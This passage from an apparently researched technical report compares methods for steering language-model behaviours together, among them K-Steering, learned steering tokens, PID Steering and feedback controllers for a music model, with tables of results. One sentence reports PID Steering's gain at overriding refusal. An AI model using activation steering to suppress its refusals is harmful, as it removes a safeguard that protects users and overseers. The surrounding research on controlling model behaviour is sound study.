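The main experiments used one step, which makes the method similar to adding vectors. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step toward two behaviors is the average of two vectors, computed for the current activations. The method can respond to its own effect only when it takes several steps, because each new gradient is computed at the activation the previous step produced.

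Oozeer and colleagues tested it on two new datasets, one with six conversational tones and one with ten debating styles. They scored the steered text with a second classifier, which uses the model's final layer. The table shows how much steering raised the average probability of the target labels in OLMo-2-7B, at the largest strength for which a judge considered the text coherent.

| Targets | Average of fixed vectors | K-Steering | Largest possible gain |
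|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Two tones | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Three tones | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| One style | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Two styles | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Three styles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The last column is this report's calculation and does not appear in the paper. The classifier's probabilities must sum to 1, so three target labels can average at most one third each, however well the steering works. The gains shrink as targets are added, but the largest possible gain shrinks too, so the drop alone doesn't show interference. As a share of the largest possible gain, K-Steering's gain is no smaller with two or three tones than with one. On debating styles, that share is about as large with two targets as with one, but smaller with three.

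Across all models, K-Steering beat the averaged vectors in 14 of 15 such comparisons. Oozeer and colleagues also gave a judge model the combinations on which the classifier measured the biggest difference, and its verdict matched the classifier's in only 10 of 15 cases. With three targets, the judge model rated the averaged vectors higher in three of five cases. When they steered at every layer instead of just one, neither method clearly won. They did not compare K-Steering with asking for the tones in the prompt.

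### Learning a word for "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) add trained vectors to the model's input, as if they were extra words, instead of changing its activations. Each behavior has its own vector, called a steering token. To train it, they run the model with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and adjust the token until the model predicts nearly the same text with the token in place of the instruction.

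They then freeze the behavior tokens and train another token to mean "and". It sits between two behavior tokens and learns from pairs of written instructions in the same way. A penalty keeps it at right angles to the behavior tokens so that it can't become a copy of one.

Each of the 15 behaviors is a constraint on language, word count, sentence count or letter case that a program can check. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every constraint in a combination. "New" combinations include at least one behavior that was not used to train the "and" token.

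| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behavior tokens only | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behavior tokens with "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The learned "and" helps, because the model's ordinary embedding of the word "and" recovered only part of the benefit on new combinations (66.4% and 47.1%). But reordering the tokens in triples still changed accuracy by about 25 points on average, compared with 18 points for reordering instructions.

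The result for added vectors is weak evidence about steering vectors in general. The outputs were broken, averaging 1.1 out of 5 for quality, whereas Kang and colleagues got readable answers when they combined language and brevity vectors. Exact word counts are also unusually hard to achieve by adding a fixed vector.

The rate at which a model meets all its constraints can fall as constraints are added, even without interference. If a model meets each constraint 85% of the time, independently, it will meet two together 72% of the time and three together 61% of the time.

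The tokens have only a small advantage over written instructions. On new pairs, they were more than a point better in two of seven models, more than a point worse in one, and about equal in the other four. Tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in all seven, by 0.3 to 9.6 points on pairs and 2.4 to 12.7 on triples. Radevski and colleagues criticize earlier work for omitting the simple baseline of written instructions. They cite MAT-Steer, which was compared with examples in the prompt instead.

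### Adding one more behavior

An operator who has honesty, refusal and sycophancy working may later want warmth. The work this takes differs a great deal:

| Method | What the operator has to train |
|---|---|
| Conditional steering | A vector, a condition vector and a threshold for the new behavior |
| Projection-aware steering | A direction and a boundary for the new behavior |
| MAT-Steer | All the vectors and gates again |
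| K-Steering | The classifier again, with one more label |
| Steering tokens | One token for the new behavior |

Radevski and colleagues point out a problem with MAT-Steer's orthogonality term, which ties every vector to every other. An operator adding a behavior could perhaps freeze the old vectors and train only the new one, but the old gates would not have been trained on examples of the new behavior. Retraining K-Steering's classifier takes little compute, but the operator must also calibrate the steering strength for every new combination of labels.

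Of the methods here, only steering tokens have been tested directly on adding behaviors later. Accuracy on pairs of behaviors fell from 90.9% to 76.9% when the pair included a behavior that the "and" token had not been trained with. Accuracy with written instructions fell even more on the same pairs, so the new behaviors were probably just harder.

Whichever method the operator chooses, the new behavior's cross-effects still need measuring.

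### Feedback from layer to layer

Nguyen and colleagues (not the Nguyen who worked on MAT-Steer) base PID Steering on the standard industrial controller, which is named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. An industrial controller acts repeatedly over time, so PID Steering treats each layer of the model as one time step.

The error r(k) is the usual difference-of-means vector at layer k. In the sequential version, the average for the undesired behavior includes the effects of steering at earlier layers. The push at layer k is

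u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The proportional term corrects the current error. Ordinary steering has only this term, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that it can leave a permanent offset when something keeps disturbing the activations. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps correcting while an offset remains, but it can overshoot. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by weakening the correction when the error is falling quickly.

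Suppose the errors along one direction at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the proportional, integral and derivative constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, the proportional term contributes 1, the integral term 0.6 and the derivative term −0.05, for a total push of 1.55.

On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5%, compared with 0.7% for the same sequential method with only the proportional term. On Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the proportional-only version. The improvement in overriding refusal was only about two points in most models.

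These controllers regulate activations rather than behavior scores. Even when the error is zero, meaning the average activation matches its target, the model may still be more toxic or less honest than the operator wants. The averages come from training prompts, so the engineer computes the pushes in advance, and nothing checks whether the steering is working while the model answers a user.

The main experiments each steer one behavior or one image style and check for side effects only on general ability, so they provide no evidence about interference between behaviors. Steering two behaviors would create a new problem for the sequential version, because the first behavior's pushes would change the activations used to calculate the second behavior's errors.

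### Two controllers on a piece of music

*Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback during generation to steer two attributes, pitch and note length, in a model that writes orchestral music note by note. The ordinary steering vectors for these attributes overlap heavily, with a cosine of up to 0.81.

The controller uses features from a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the strongest 128 at each step and sets the rest to zero, which also removes the effect of weak steering. At each step, the controller measures the average strength of 32 features linked to the attribute, compares it with a target and adjusts the steering strength. If the features stay at zero, the integral term grows until the steering is strong enough to bring them into the top 128.

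For two attributes, they made the vectors orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt method and gave each its own controller. They also had to double the number of surviving features, because the first attribute's features kept displacing the second's. The baseline is fixed-strength steering with the same orthogonal vectors and doubled limit. Each row covers 20 pieces, and lower damage is better.

| Opening passage and target | Damage: feedback / fixed | Both attributes on target: feedback / fixed |
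|---|---|---|
| No opening passage | 0.47 / 2.19 | 90% / 95% |
| Low and short to high and long | 4.13 / 3.72 | 80% / 75% |
| High and long to low and short | 5.21 / 3.61 | 95% / 90% |
| Low and long to high and short | 2.36 / 2.85 | 80% / 85% |
| High and short to low and long | 1.92 / 4.30 | 100% / 100% |

The success rates are effectively tied, since one piece of music accounts for 5 points. With an opening passage, feedback had better damage scores when pitch and length had to move in opposite directions and worse scores when they had to move together. Opposite moves are harder when vectors overlap, so feedback may help where coupling does the most harm. With 20 pieces per row, this pattern could also be chance.

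Feedback also steered much less strongly: the controllers settled at strengths of about 1.15 for pitch and 1.05 for length, while the fixed method used 3.0 throughout. When Prokopiou and colleagues lengthened notes alone at a fixed strength of 1.0, more of the notes stayed in key than with feedback (91.3% against 84.7%). A weaker fixed method might therefore have done as well as feedback on both attributes. Both methods used orthogonal vectors, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonalization.

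Bristol designed the relative gain for systems in which two controllers each measure one output and adjust one input. Here the outputs are feature strengths, which the software already records at every step, so two short tests with the controllers off would give the full gain matrix.
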